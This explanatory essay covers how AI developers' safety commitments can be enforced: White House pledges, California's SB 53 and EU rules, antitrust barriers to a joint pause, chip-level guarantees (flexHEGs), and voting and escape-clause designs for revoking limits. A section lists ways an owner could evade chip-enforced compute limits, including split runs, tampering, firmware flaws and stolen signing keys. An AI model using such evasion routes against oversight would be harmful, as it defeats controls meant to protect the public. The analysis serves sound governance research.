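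### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and searched for public evidence that each company had kept them.

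OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst at showing that they protected their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the researchers used only public evidence, a zero might mean that a company had poor security or just that it had said nothing publicly about it. The scores measure how far an outsider could confirm that a company had kept its word, which a rival would need to know when deciding whether to trust it.

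These scores and the cases above don't show how often AI developers keep their restrictions. Companies choose which promises to publish, and they have reason to publish those they expect to be easy to keep or to win them customers, recruits or political goodwill. Many pledges that appear intact have never been hard to keep. The record also misses companies that quietly decide against a dangerous project, and it cannot show a broken promise by a company that made none. Anthropic's record looks worse than some of its rivals' partly because it published an unusually demanding pledge and each revision to it.

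In September 2026, the Trump administration obtained new promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which news reports also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, each company promised to set up robust internal controls to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to apply those controls, hire an external auditor to check the controls and the team, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

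These promises could improve the monitoring of AI development, but none of them limits the development itself. A company with the promised controls, team, auditor and committee could train the largest model in history and still comply fully. The auditors are also less independent than the monitors in the example, because each company chooses its own and the government does not license them.

The Cato Institute thinks the commitment may still be enforceable, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that broke a public promise. But the document sets no sanctions and does not establish who decides whether controls are "robust". The institute worries that this gives the executive wide freedom to punish companies with little justification. A penalty of unknown size is also a weak commitment device. Companies may expect the government to overlook a breach by a developer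 it favours, and a developer it dislikes may be punished even if it complies.

### What the law adds

Laws can let others enforce a company's voluntary policy. The main laws that apply to frontier developers' safety policies do this to different degrees.

| Law | What a developer must do | Can it weaken its own policy? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
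| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with most incident reports due within 72 hours | Yes, with disclosure |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Set limits on acceptable risk, apply them and tell regulators about changes | Only within limits, because the EU's AI Act separately requires it to reduce serious risks |
| US deception law | Avoid misleading consumers or investors | Usually, if it is honest about the change |

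SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own published framework or to make materially false statements about following it. This improves on a voluntary pledge, which a company could break in secret without breaking any law. But the law holds a developer only to its current framework. A developer can rewrite a rule it finds inconvenient and has 30 days after the change to publish the new text. This is nearly the opposite of a timelock, because the public may learn of the change only after it takes effect.

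A company can also decide which of its promises the law will cover. Anthropic meets these requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and leaves its scaling policy voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts a dispute over the compliance framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised it as weaker than the scaling policy, with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei replied by listing choices Anthropic had made to its own disadvantage, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. Those choices are evidence of the company's intentions, but they do not make the scaling policy enforceable.

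The penalties are small too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. In late November investors valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion, so the maximum fine for one violation was less than a millionth of the company's value. A fine that size will not deter a developer with much to gain. Publicity and the risk of further lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have avoided that ban by editing its own policy. The final version dropped the ban and followed California's approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

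The EU's rules come closest to a minimum standard that a company cannot lower. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are those large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code of practice, under which they define how much risk is acceptable and use that definition to decide whether to proceed. A signatory can revise its definition, but it must explain the change to the EU's AI Office, and it still has a duty to reduce the risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum therefore grows with the company, as it must to remain effective if the company becomes more powerful. How much the rules restrict a company still depends largely on how strictly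 the Commission judges that company's definition of acceptable risk.

American deception law is older and broader. The FTC can act against companies whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A developer that promised to pause while secretly training a model might break this law, but one that openly announced a weaker policy for its future conduct usually would not. An open change can still be unlawful if people have already relied on the earlier promise. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading products, with unfairly applying a loosened privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a pledge about future AI training the same way, because it would be hard to identify what each customer had given up by relying on it.

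Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, it also has to avoid misleading them about its safety commitments. It might be liable under securities law if it claimed to follow a policy it was ignoring. But shareholders can sue over a false statement only if it cost them money, and they might profit if Anthropic broke a restriction.

### Why a joint pause might be illegal

If rivals' progress is a main reason developers drop their restrictions, the obvious solution is for all the leading developers to stop together. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. But American antitrust law may forbid such an agreement.

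Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

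Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public from dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would harm people outside any deal. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

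The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others building similar models all pause.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Strength as a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak: each can resume at will |
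| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still halts another's work | Stronger, if the contracts carry penalties |
| The developers agree with one another to pause | High | Potentially strongest, but a court might refuse to enforce it |

Notifying rivals, verifying compliance and punishing defectors would make a pause credible, but they also make it legally dangerous because they help to prove that an agreement exists. A penalty clause in an illegal agreement also would not work as a commitment device, because the defector could ask a court to void it.

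Holland & Knight suggests that a court would treat developers more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. This would reduce the companies' legal risk but leave each of them free to race. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection, because it was written for competitors that pool their research and fits poorly when they agree to do less of it. Embedded evaluators avoid most of the antitrust risk, because each company can admit them on its own.

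Several remedies would need the government's help. Amodei has suggested that officials could mediate between companies or waive antitrust restrictions. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants them to explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Felstead also warns against a general exemption, since companies could use safety as a pretext for ordinary collusion. Any exemption should therefore be narrow and conditional.

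He thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop when its models reached specified capabilities, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with one another. He considers this the least likely remedy in the near term. Unlike the pledges and pauses of 2026, a statute would prevent companies from releasing themselves from the restriction without first persuading Congress to change the law.

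## Could chips enforce a restriction that their owner wants to drop?

A law restrains a developer only while the legislature keeps it and somebody enforces it. Some researchers propose building the limit into the AI chips instead, so that a developer that changed its mind could not use its own hardware for the forbidden training run. They call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early sketch of the idea, included a clock protected against tampering and rules that several parties would sign and periodically renew.

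Three linked reports from April 2025 develop the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues) gives an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie) discusses treaties.

### How a chip could hold its owner to a limit

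A flexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in and out. The enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor. If somebody tries to open it, sensors trigger a response that wipes the device's secret keys and can also permanently disable the chip.

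The guarantee processor applies a ruleset stored in its firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. The manufacturer installs the first ruleset, and later changes need digital signatures from whoever has authority over the rules, which could be the chip's owner or a group of states. If the developer in the example could sign changes alone, it could lift the limit at any time.

To enforce the developer's limit, the chips would have to count computation jointly, because a large training run uses thousands of them. The count would work as follows:

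1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip.
2. When the chip sends results to another chip, the processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed and how much each one did.
3. The receiving processor adds any new contributors to its own log.
4. If further work would take the total over the limit, the processor blocks it.

The log has to list each contributor separately. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the results to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends them back. If the first chip added the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000.

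Rivals also need proof that the limit is active. The guarantee processor can sign a certificate stating which ruleset the chip is running, or that a model took less than a certain amount of computation. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the certificate doesn't have to reveal the model's design or the exact amount of computation. IFP, an American think tank, notes that software alone could in theory prove some such claims, but with far too much overhead for AI work.

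A developer might still try to split one large run into several small ones. It could save a half-trained model, load it again as if it were ordinary data and restart the count. Petrie and Aarne suggest a waiting period before unexplained data can enter the system. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. It is harder to stop a developer from training several networks, each below the limit, and then combining them. Petrie and colleagues think a lower limit could compensate for this.

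Chips can enforce only rules that engineers can state precisely, such as a cap on computation. With present methods, engineers cannot state a rule that a model must be "safe" precisely enough for a chip to enforce it.

### A promise the owner cannot take back

Petrie and colleagues propose that owners could place a restriction on their own chips for a fixed period. During that period, not even the owner could remove the restriction, and others could verify that it was in place. A developer's pledge would then no longer depend on its directors' willingness to follow their own procedure.

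A fixed term reassures rivals less as it runs out, so participants would also promise to renew early. Suppose the developer binds its chips for 12 months and promises to renew whenever six months remain. If it misses a renewal, its rivals find out six months before the restriction expires. That is as much notice as the pledge's six-month timelock gives them, but the developer can't shorten it by ignoring the rules.

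Nothing in the chip forces the owner to renew. It would also be hard to program a commitment that takes effect only if a rival makes the same one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns binding a few chips at a time, so neither risks much before the other responds.

Revoking the pledge takes the votes of seven of the developer's nine directors, but if each renewal needs a majority vote, five directors can end the restriction by voting against renewal. The board should instead instruct someone outside the company to renew it unless seven directors object.

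### Who can change the rules?

Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a shared ruleset in which each update has a limited lifetime, perhaps three months. A chip that has not received a new update by then locks, whereas a chip under a binding commitment becomes free when the commitment expires. Locking the chip stops its owner from escaping the rules by letting them lapse, or from avoiding a stricter rule by never installing it.

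In the basic design, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules. If they can't agree, a majority can extend the existing rules. Variations give vetoes to different parties.

| Arrangement | If the parties disagree | Who gains a veto |
|---|---|---|
| All approvers sign changes; a majority can extend | The old rules continue if a majority agrees | Any approver over changes; half or more over continued use |
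| k of n votes approve changes | The old rules continue until they expire | Any group with n − k + 1 votes, over changes |
| All approvers sign every renewal; no extensions | All chips lock | Any approver, over everybody's chips |
| Any one approver can extend | The old rules can continue | Any approver over changes; only all of them together over continued use |
| Expired chips fall back to a baseline ruleset | Only small or pre-approved work continues | Those who can block renewal, over advanced work only |
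| Rules can only become looser | Owners keep the rules they have | Each owner over tightening; approvers over loosening |

In the developer's pledge, the supermajority rule makes the limit hard to loosen. Requiring approvers to be unanimous also makes it hard to tighten, because the approver most willing to take risks can block every new restriction. Adding approvers makes a veto more likely.

A supermajority can act faster, but it can also act against one member. Aarne and Petrie imagine the other states slowing down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. Major states would therefore probably demand enough votes to block changes alone, which means three votes if changes need seven of nine. States that do not know whether they will be in the minority might still accept a supermajority rule, since it could also restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. Smaller states could share a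 single approver's seat.

Expiry also makes blackmail possible, because a state that had secretly freed its own chips could lock everybody else's by refusing to sign a renewal. Letting a majority extend the old rules prevents this, although with only three approvers, any two could still threaten the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly approve a stricter update while secretly extending the old rules for a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and blocks conflicting ones, but they leave the details to future research.

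A baseline ruleset would reduce the damage from a deadlock. Instead of locking, an expired chip would still run small computations or models that the approvers had permanently cleared. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. But nobody could force owners to fix a flaw in the baseline, so a loophole might last as long as the chips.

Rules that restrict later updates could also protect owners, for example by forbidding any update that makes chips report to a government. The same kind of rule could entrench a limit on training. But engineers would have to define every forbidden change precisely and build the definition into firmware that nobody could alter. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions. Without such rules, an update can change who must approve later updates, so approvers could first weaken the voting rule and then the limit.

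A simpler rule of this kind is a ratchet that only lets restrictions loosen. Designers could create one by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. A ratchet might suit governments that wanted to ban all large workloads after a recent serious accident, then permit particular kinds as evidence of their safety accumulated, but it would not suit a developer that expected to need tighter limits later. Owners might accept strict initial rules more readily if they knew the rules could not get stricter. However, because updates would be voluntary, nobody could make owners install security fixes.

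### When would two states keep the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie's simple model of an AI race, mentioned earlier, is a game between two rival states that have made an agreement of this kind. Each state either complies or secretly defects. Once one state discovers the other's defection, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins.

Compliance by both is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth W, and losing it is worth 0. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability h, which is also worth 0. If there is no catastrophe, the state that defected first wins with probability f. The expected values are therefore

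first defector: f(1 − h)W

other state: (1 − f)(1 − h)W.

Neither state gains by defecting first if

f(1 − h)W < 1.

The game accounts for detection and breakout time only through f. If the other state notices quickly, the race is nearly even and f is close to 50%. If the violator can get far ahead before anyone notices, f is higher.

In the main numerical case, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. The agreement is then stable if f is below 1 / (0.9 × 1.5), or 74%.

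| First defector's chance of winning | Its expected value | The other state's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 74% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.27 |

If each month of undetected work added four percentage points to a 50 percent chance of winning, the inspectors would have about six months to discover a violation before defection became worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If W is 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to 56%, so even a small head start could break the agreement. Raising h, the risk of catastrophe, to a third would bring the threshold back to 75%. If h is greater than 1 − 1/W, no head start makes defection worthwhile. That cutoff is 33% when W is 1.5 and 50% when W is 2.

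Aarne and Petrie chose 10% partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They expect the danger to be higher without an agreement. But the game depends on what the two governments believe, and they may disagree, so the agreement's stability depends on whichever government is more tempted to break it.

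Chips that enforce the rules could make an agreement less stable than chips that only report what their owners do. If the chips only report, a state that discovers cheating can respond at once with all its computing power. If they enforce the rules, a state that finds a way around them can use its own chips freely while its rival's remain restricted. If this raised f to 85% (an illustrative figure), defection would be worth 1.15 in the main case, and the agreement would fail. But when an agreement that relies on reporting collapses, both sides can immediately use large amounts of unrestricted computing power for the forbidden work.

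A similar calculation applies to joining. With the values in the main case, a leading state with an 80% chance of winning would stay out, because racing is worth 1.08 to it. The leader might join if the trailing state offered concessions worth more than 0.08, or if the leader came to see the risk of catastrophe as 20%, which would cut the value of racing to 0.96.

Aarne and Petrie admit that the game is crude. It gives defeat by a rival the same value as extinction, though most governments would surely prefer defeat. If defeat were worth 0.3 (again an illustrative figure), the 74% threshold would fall to 68%. States in the game can only comply or defect, and any detected violation ends the agreement. A state that is certain to win cannot slow down to make its own work safer, which is why a high enough risk always deters it. Aarne and Petrie expect their main conclusions to hold in a more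 realistic model, but the exact thresholds deserve little trust.

### How a developer or state could escape

The easiest way to evade the restriction is to use other chips. A developer that restricted half its chips could train on the rest, so rivals would need a reliable count of all the developer's chips. A state that makes chips could leave a treaty gradually by producing new ones without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international register of chips and chip factories, with random inspections. They would probably exempt consumer graphics chips, which they consider too scattered for anyone to collect in large numbers unnoticed.

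Existing chips would also remain important for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in flexHEGs would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers began work. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, that would not happen before the end of 2028. Adding parts or new firmware to existing chips would be quicker but probably less secure.

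Somebody could also sabotage the devices during production. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for thorough testing. If inspectors sample a fraction p and an attacker has compromised n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If inspectors sample one device in 1,000 and 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance that the sample misses them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so they have a 63% chance of picking at least one. They catch the attacker only if they also recognise the flaw. If they recognised the flaw in half of the compromised devices they inspected, the chance of catching the attacker would be 39%. Sampling three devices in 1,000 and recognising every flaw would raise it to 95%.

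Small numbers of compromised devices are harder to find. The original sampling rate would detect at least one of 100 compromised devices only 9.5% of the time, and a single compromised device 0.1% of the time. This matters because an attacker might need 1,000 chips for a forbidden training run but only one to steal a finished model. Shipping each customer a random mix of devices would help, because an attacker could not simply buy the whole compromised batch.

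An owner might instead tamper with chips after delivery. Seals that reveal tampering are enough to deter an owner that wants to cheat in secret, but not one that openly abandons its commitment. A binding commitment therefore also needs an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can remove the limit. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break the best existing enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

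Even if the owner could unlock the chips, having to do so one at a time could help protect the restriction. If unlocking each chip took a technician one day (an illustrative figure), 100 technicians would need 100 days to unlock 10,000 chips, and somebody might notice. A firmware flaw would be far worse, because it might let the owner unlock every chip at once.

Finally, an attacker could steal the approvers' signing keys, much as the Ronin thieves did. The approvers could also agree to drop the limit, and the chips could not stop them because they have the authority to change it.

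### Processors from rival blocs

If two blocs cannot agree on a guarantee processor they both trust, each could supply its own. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that passes everything through both processors and locks if their outputs differ. A hidden flaw in one processor would not be enough to evade the limit, because the other would produce a different output. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. The second processor might raise the extra cost of the security features from 5% to 10%.

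Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. They could nest one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Or each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a good reason to make them strong.

Evading the restriction requires compromising both of the duplicate processors, but compromising either one is enough to shut down the chip. A bloc that had hidden a flaw in its own processor could make it produce wrong answers during a crisis and shut down its rival's chips. Suppose, for illustration, that each processor has a 5% chance of being under hostile control, independently of the other. The chance that both are compromised is only 0.25%, but the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.75%. Ordinary faults would cause further shutdowns.

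Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors that vote. If any two could outvote the third, one compromised processor could neither lift the limit nor lock the device. If each had the same 5% chance of being compromised, two or more would be compromised only 0.7% of the time. But the third processor would have to come from someone both blocs trusted, and the duplicate design is meant for blocs that haven't found anyone like that.

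### What engineers have built

By August 2025, engineers had published tests of some parts of a flexHEG, but not of a complete device that could hold an unwilling owner to a limit. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that uses detailed measurements of power consumption. Some commercial AI chips can already encrypt data and prove how they are configured, though manufacturers built these features for customers' security rather than for enforcing treaties. Petrie and colleagues also cite a prototype that lets an outsider test a model without the outsider seeing the model or the developer seeing the test.

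Secure enclosures have a longer history. IBM and Private Machines sell devices with the highest rating under an American standard for protecting cryptographic equipment. Engineers would have to adapt such enclosures to AI chips, which are larger and give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports tests of physically destroying chips as a response to tampering. Some arrangements destroyed the chip and others failed. The researchers left connecting the mechanism to advanced tamper sensors for later work.

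Companies or governments may have gone further than these tests by December 2026 without publishing their results. But a developer could not responsibly base an irrevocable pledge on the published tests. It would need evidence that the counting, the enclosure and the update process worked together, and still worked after skilled attackers had tried to defeat them.

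## When should revocation remain possible?

A restriction that nobody can lift stays in force even if it contains a mistake. Voting thresholds and timelocks obstruct justified revocations as well as reckless ones, so the developer in the example also needs a way to correct a bad limit.

### Two ways for a vote to go wrong

Suppose each of the nine directors independently has a 0.7 chance of judging correctly whether revocation is justified (this figure and those in the examples below are illustrative). The board can then revoke a sound restriction because enough directors make the same mistake, or keep a bad one because too few see the problem.

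| Votes needed, out of 9 | Wrongful revocations that pass | Justified revocations that pass | Best if a wrongful revocation does this many times the harm of a blocked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 90.1% | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 73.0% | 2.3 to 13 |
| 7 | 0.4% | 46.3% | 13 to 69 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 19.6% | 69 to 377 |
| 9 | 0.002% | 4.0% | 377 to 2,050 |

Raising the threshold from five votes to seven nearly eliminates wrongful revocation, but it also blocks more than half of the justified ones.

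The last column assumes that revocation is as likely to be justified as not. Each yes vote is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely when revocation is justified as when it isn't, and each no vote cancels one yes vote. If k directors vote yes, 2k − 9 uncancelled yes votes remain. Let q be the chance, before the vote, that revocation is justified, W the harm of a wrongful revocation and M the harm of wrongly keeping the restriction. The board should revoke if

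(0.7/0.3)²ᵏ⁻⁹ > (1 − q)W / (qM).

If only one proposed revocation in ten is justified, requiring seven votes is best when a wrongful revocation does 1.4 to 7.7 times as much harm as blocking a justified one, rather than 13 to 69 times.

The harm of each error depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it. A board that wrongly keeps a restriction can vote again the next year. If the directors judged afresh each time, a justified revocation would pass, on average, about 14 months after the first vote under the seven-vote rule and within about six weeks under a simple majority. Over ten yearly votes, the board would wrongly revoke a sound restriction 4% of the time under the seven-vote rule and 65% of the time under a simple majority. A high threshold therefore looks better if a year's delay is tolerable and a wrongful revocation could lead to a model that nobody can recall. But delay can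 also do permanent harm, for example if a careless rival takes the lead while the developer waits.

The directors may also favor revocation because they would profit from it. Suppose this raises the chance that a director supports a wrongful revocation from 0.3 to 0.5, and a justified one from 0.7 to 0.85. If revocation requires seven votes, 9% of wrongful revocations and 86% of justified ones would pass. These rates are close to those of an unbiased board that requires five votes, so a supermajority rule can partly correct for a known bias.

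### Making escape expensive

Central banks face a similar problem. A strict rule against inflation is credible, but it prevents the bank from helping in a severe recession. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does, and letting the government overrule the banker, with a penalty for doing so. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) explains that the banker then acts independently in normal times but must respond to large shocks to avoid being overruled.

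In a simplified version for the developer, a cautious arbitrator decides how far to raise the training limit in an emergency. Left alone, the arbitrator would allow half the increase that the board wants. The board's loss is the square of the shortfall, and it loses 25 if it overrules the arbitrator.

If the board wants an increase of 6, the arbitrator allows 3. The loss is 9, so the board accepts the decision. If the board wants 16, an increase of 8 would leave a loss of 64, and the board would overrule it. The arbitrator therefore allows 11, which reduces the loss to 25, the most the board will accept. Because the board could overrule the arbitrator, the arbitrator relaxes the limit in the emergency, and the board never has to overrule it.

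Lohmann showed that this arrangement does better than a fully independent banker, whether the banker shares society's preferences or is more conservative. Her result assumes that the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of overruling the banker, which Mihov and Sibert consider implausible. They add that nobody can define in advance exactly which circumstances justify an override. British law, for instance, let the Treasury instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", and a government might claim that an ordinary downturn qualified.

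One proposed alternative is to have a committee with overlapping terms set monetary policy. New members who secretly favour inflation have a reason to vote against it at first, to gain a reputation for toughness, unless an economic shock is large enough to make that too damaging. A company could stagger its directors' terms and publish their votes for the same purpose. This would work only if new directors cared what outsiders expected them to do later.

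A more basic problem with applying Lohmann's mechanism to AI is that a developer's willingness to bear the cost of escaping does not show whether it has a good reason to leave or is just strongly tempted. With a fixed cost, a developer will escape only when the gain is large enough to justify it. That makes sense if a large gain indicates a real emergency. In AI, however, the gain may be largest when a developer is close to a very powerful model, which could also be when the restriction matters most.

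*Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) argues that breaking a commitment has consequences because an audience can notice the breach and punish it. Voters can remove a government, but they can't follow the details of monetary policy or coordinate on a complicated rule for when to forgive a breach. Specialists who follow the central bank can better judge whether circumstances justified a change. An AI developer with only a general audience might be punished as severely for correcting a flawed test as for abandoning safety. Well-informed evaluators could excuse the correction, provided they could see the evidence and the public trusted them.

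### Limits that leave room for judgment

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies which options a person should remove when they expect both temptation and useful new information. In its main example, a worker wants to save enough for retirement but may later have a good reason, which nobody else can verify, to spend more.

The model fits a developer dividing 100 units of computing power between larger models now, c, and safety work that pays off later, k. Let θ be the urgency of building larger models, which only the board observes. When the developer writes its rule, it wants to maximise the average value of

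θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure the benefits of the two kinds of work, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. When the board later makes its choice, it maximises

θU(c) + βW(k).

The factor β is less than 1 because the board gives too little weight to safety. The developer cannot write a rule that depends on θ or use payments to make the board reveal θ. It can only forbid some ways of dividing the computing power.

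Amador and colleagues found that the best rule always includes a minimum, here a minimum amount of safety work. They reasoned that a moderately tempted board could make the same choice as an unbiased board facing a more urgent need. But once the board wants more than an unbiased board would want even in the most urgent case, no possible information justifies its choice. The rule should therefore treat the most urgent cases alike. In the usual case, the cutoff θₚ satisfies

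θₚ/β = the average θ among cases at or above θₚ.

Suppose that θ is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, β is 0.8, and both kinds of benefit are logarithmic. The cutoff is then 1, and the rule reserves at least 44.4 units for safety.

| Urgency, θ | Safety work an unbiased board would choose | Safety work the biased board would choose | Safety work under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
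| 1.0 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 1.25 | 44.4 | 39.0 | 44.4 |
| 1.5 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 44.4 |

The minimum matches the unbiased choice when θ is 1.25, the average of the cases it governs. It is too low for the less urgent of those cases and too high for the more urgent ones. If β fell to 0.6, the minimum would rise to 48.3, because stronger temptation requires a stricter rule.

A minimum alone is the best rule only if cases do not become rare too quickly as urgency rises. Formally, if F(θ) is the share of cases with urgency up to θ and f(θ) is their density, F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must increase up to the cutoff. If β is 0.8, a 1% increase in urgency can reduce the density by at most about 6%. Many common distributions satisfy this condition. If it fails, the developer can improve the rule by also forbidding some intermediate choices.

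Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected two results from the original paper in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that the best rule may also have to waste some resources, even in the most urgent case. For a developer, that could mean paying a fee, which benefits nobody, to use the most permissive option.

Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a cap on government spending, which closely resembles a cap on training. But their model has no rivals, and in it slight overspending does only slightly more harm, whereas an AI developer might cross a dangerous threshold in one training run. Whoever designs a cap also needs to know how often urgent cases arise, and nobody has such figures for frontier AI.

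### Checking the reason for an exemption

A cap with no exceptions makes sense in that model because outsiders cannot check whether an emergency is real. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds an auditor who can establish the facts at a cost. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The bound party can act freely below the cap, or request an audit and receive whatever the facts justify. Auditing every case is never worthwhile, however cheap audits are.

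If audits cost more, it can be better to check only moderately large requests and let the largest through unaudited. This works only if the party that wrote the rule can stick to decisions it would later rather revise. If it can't, a cap with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worth the cost. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) finds a similar structure in World Trade Organization rules, which let governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but require them to show that circumstances justify going above it.

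Germany's debt brake shows how to write a narrower clause. Halac and Yared note that until 2010, the country's fiscal rules allowed extra borrowing to correct a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The later version requires a natural disaster or unusual emergency that is outside the government's control and has a major effect on public finances. Parliament must approve the exemption and a plan to repay the extra debt. A similar rule could require an AI developer to offset an emergency training run by accepting a lower limit the following year, although that would not undo the risks of the trained model.

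These results assume that the party obeys the rule. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time. The paper finds that weaker penalties call for a looser limit. When penalties are weak and extreme shocks are rare, the best rule allows for some breaches, each of which triggers the maximum penalty. A developer facing only small fines might likewise do better with a modest limit that it will keep than with a stricter one. But tolerating occasional breaches is much harder to defend when one breach could cause a catastrophe than when it adds to the national debt.

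### The case for an easy exit

Competition from rivals creates the strongest commercial pressure to drop a restriction, and it is also one of the better arguments for allowing a company to do so. Anthropic had already made its own pause pledge conditional because it worried about less careful rivals. In 2026 it argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what should happen next. Felstead agrees that one company's pause would achieve little. He cites a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology. The letter asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused.

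The argument depends on the leader being more careful than whoever would replace it. Suppose the leading developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, its rival would have a 10% chance if it took the lead, and mutual restraint would reduce the risk to 2%. Suppose also that if the leader stops, the rival has a 50% chance of stopping too.

| The leader's policy | Risk if the leader is more careful | Risk if both are equally careless |
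|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 5% | 10% |
| Stop, whatever the rival does | 6% | 6% |
| Stop, but resume in time to keep the lead if the rival continues | 3.5% | 6% |

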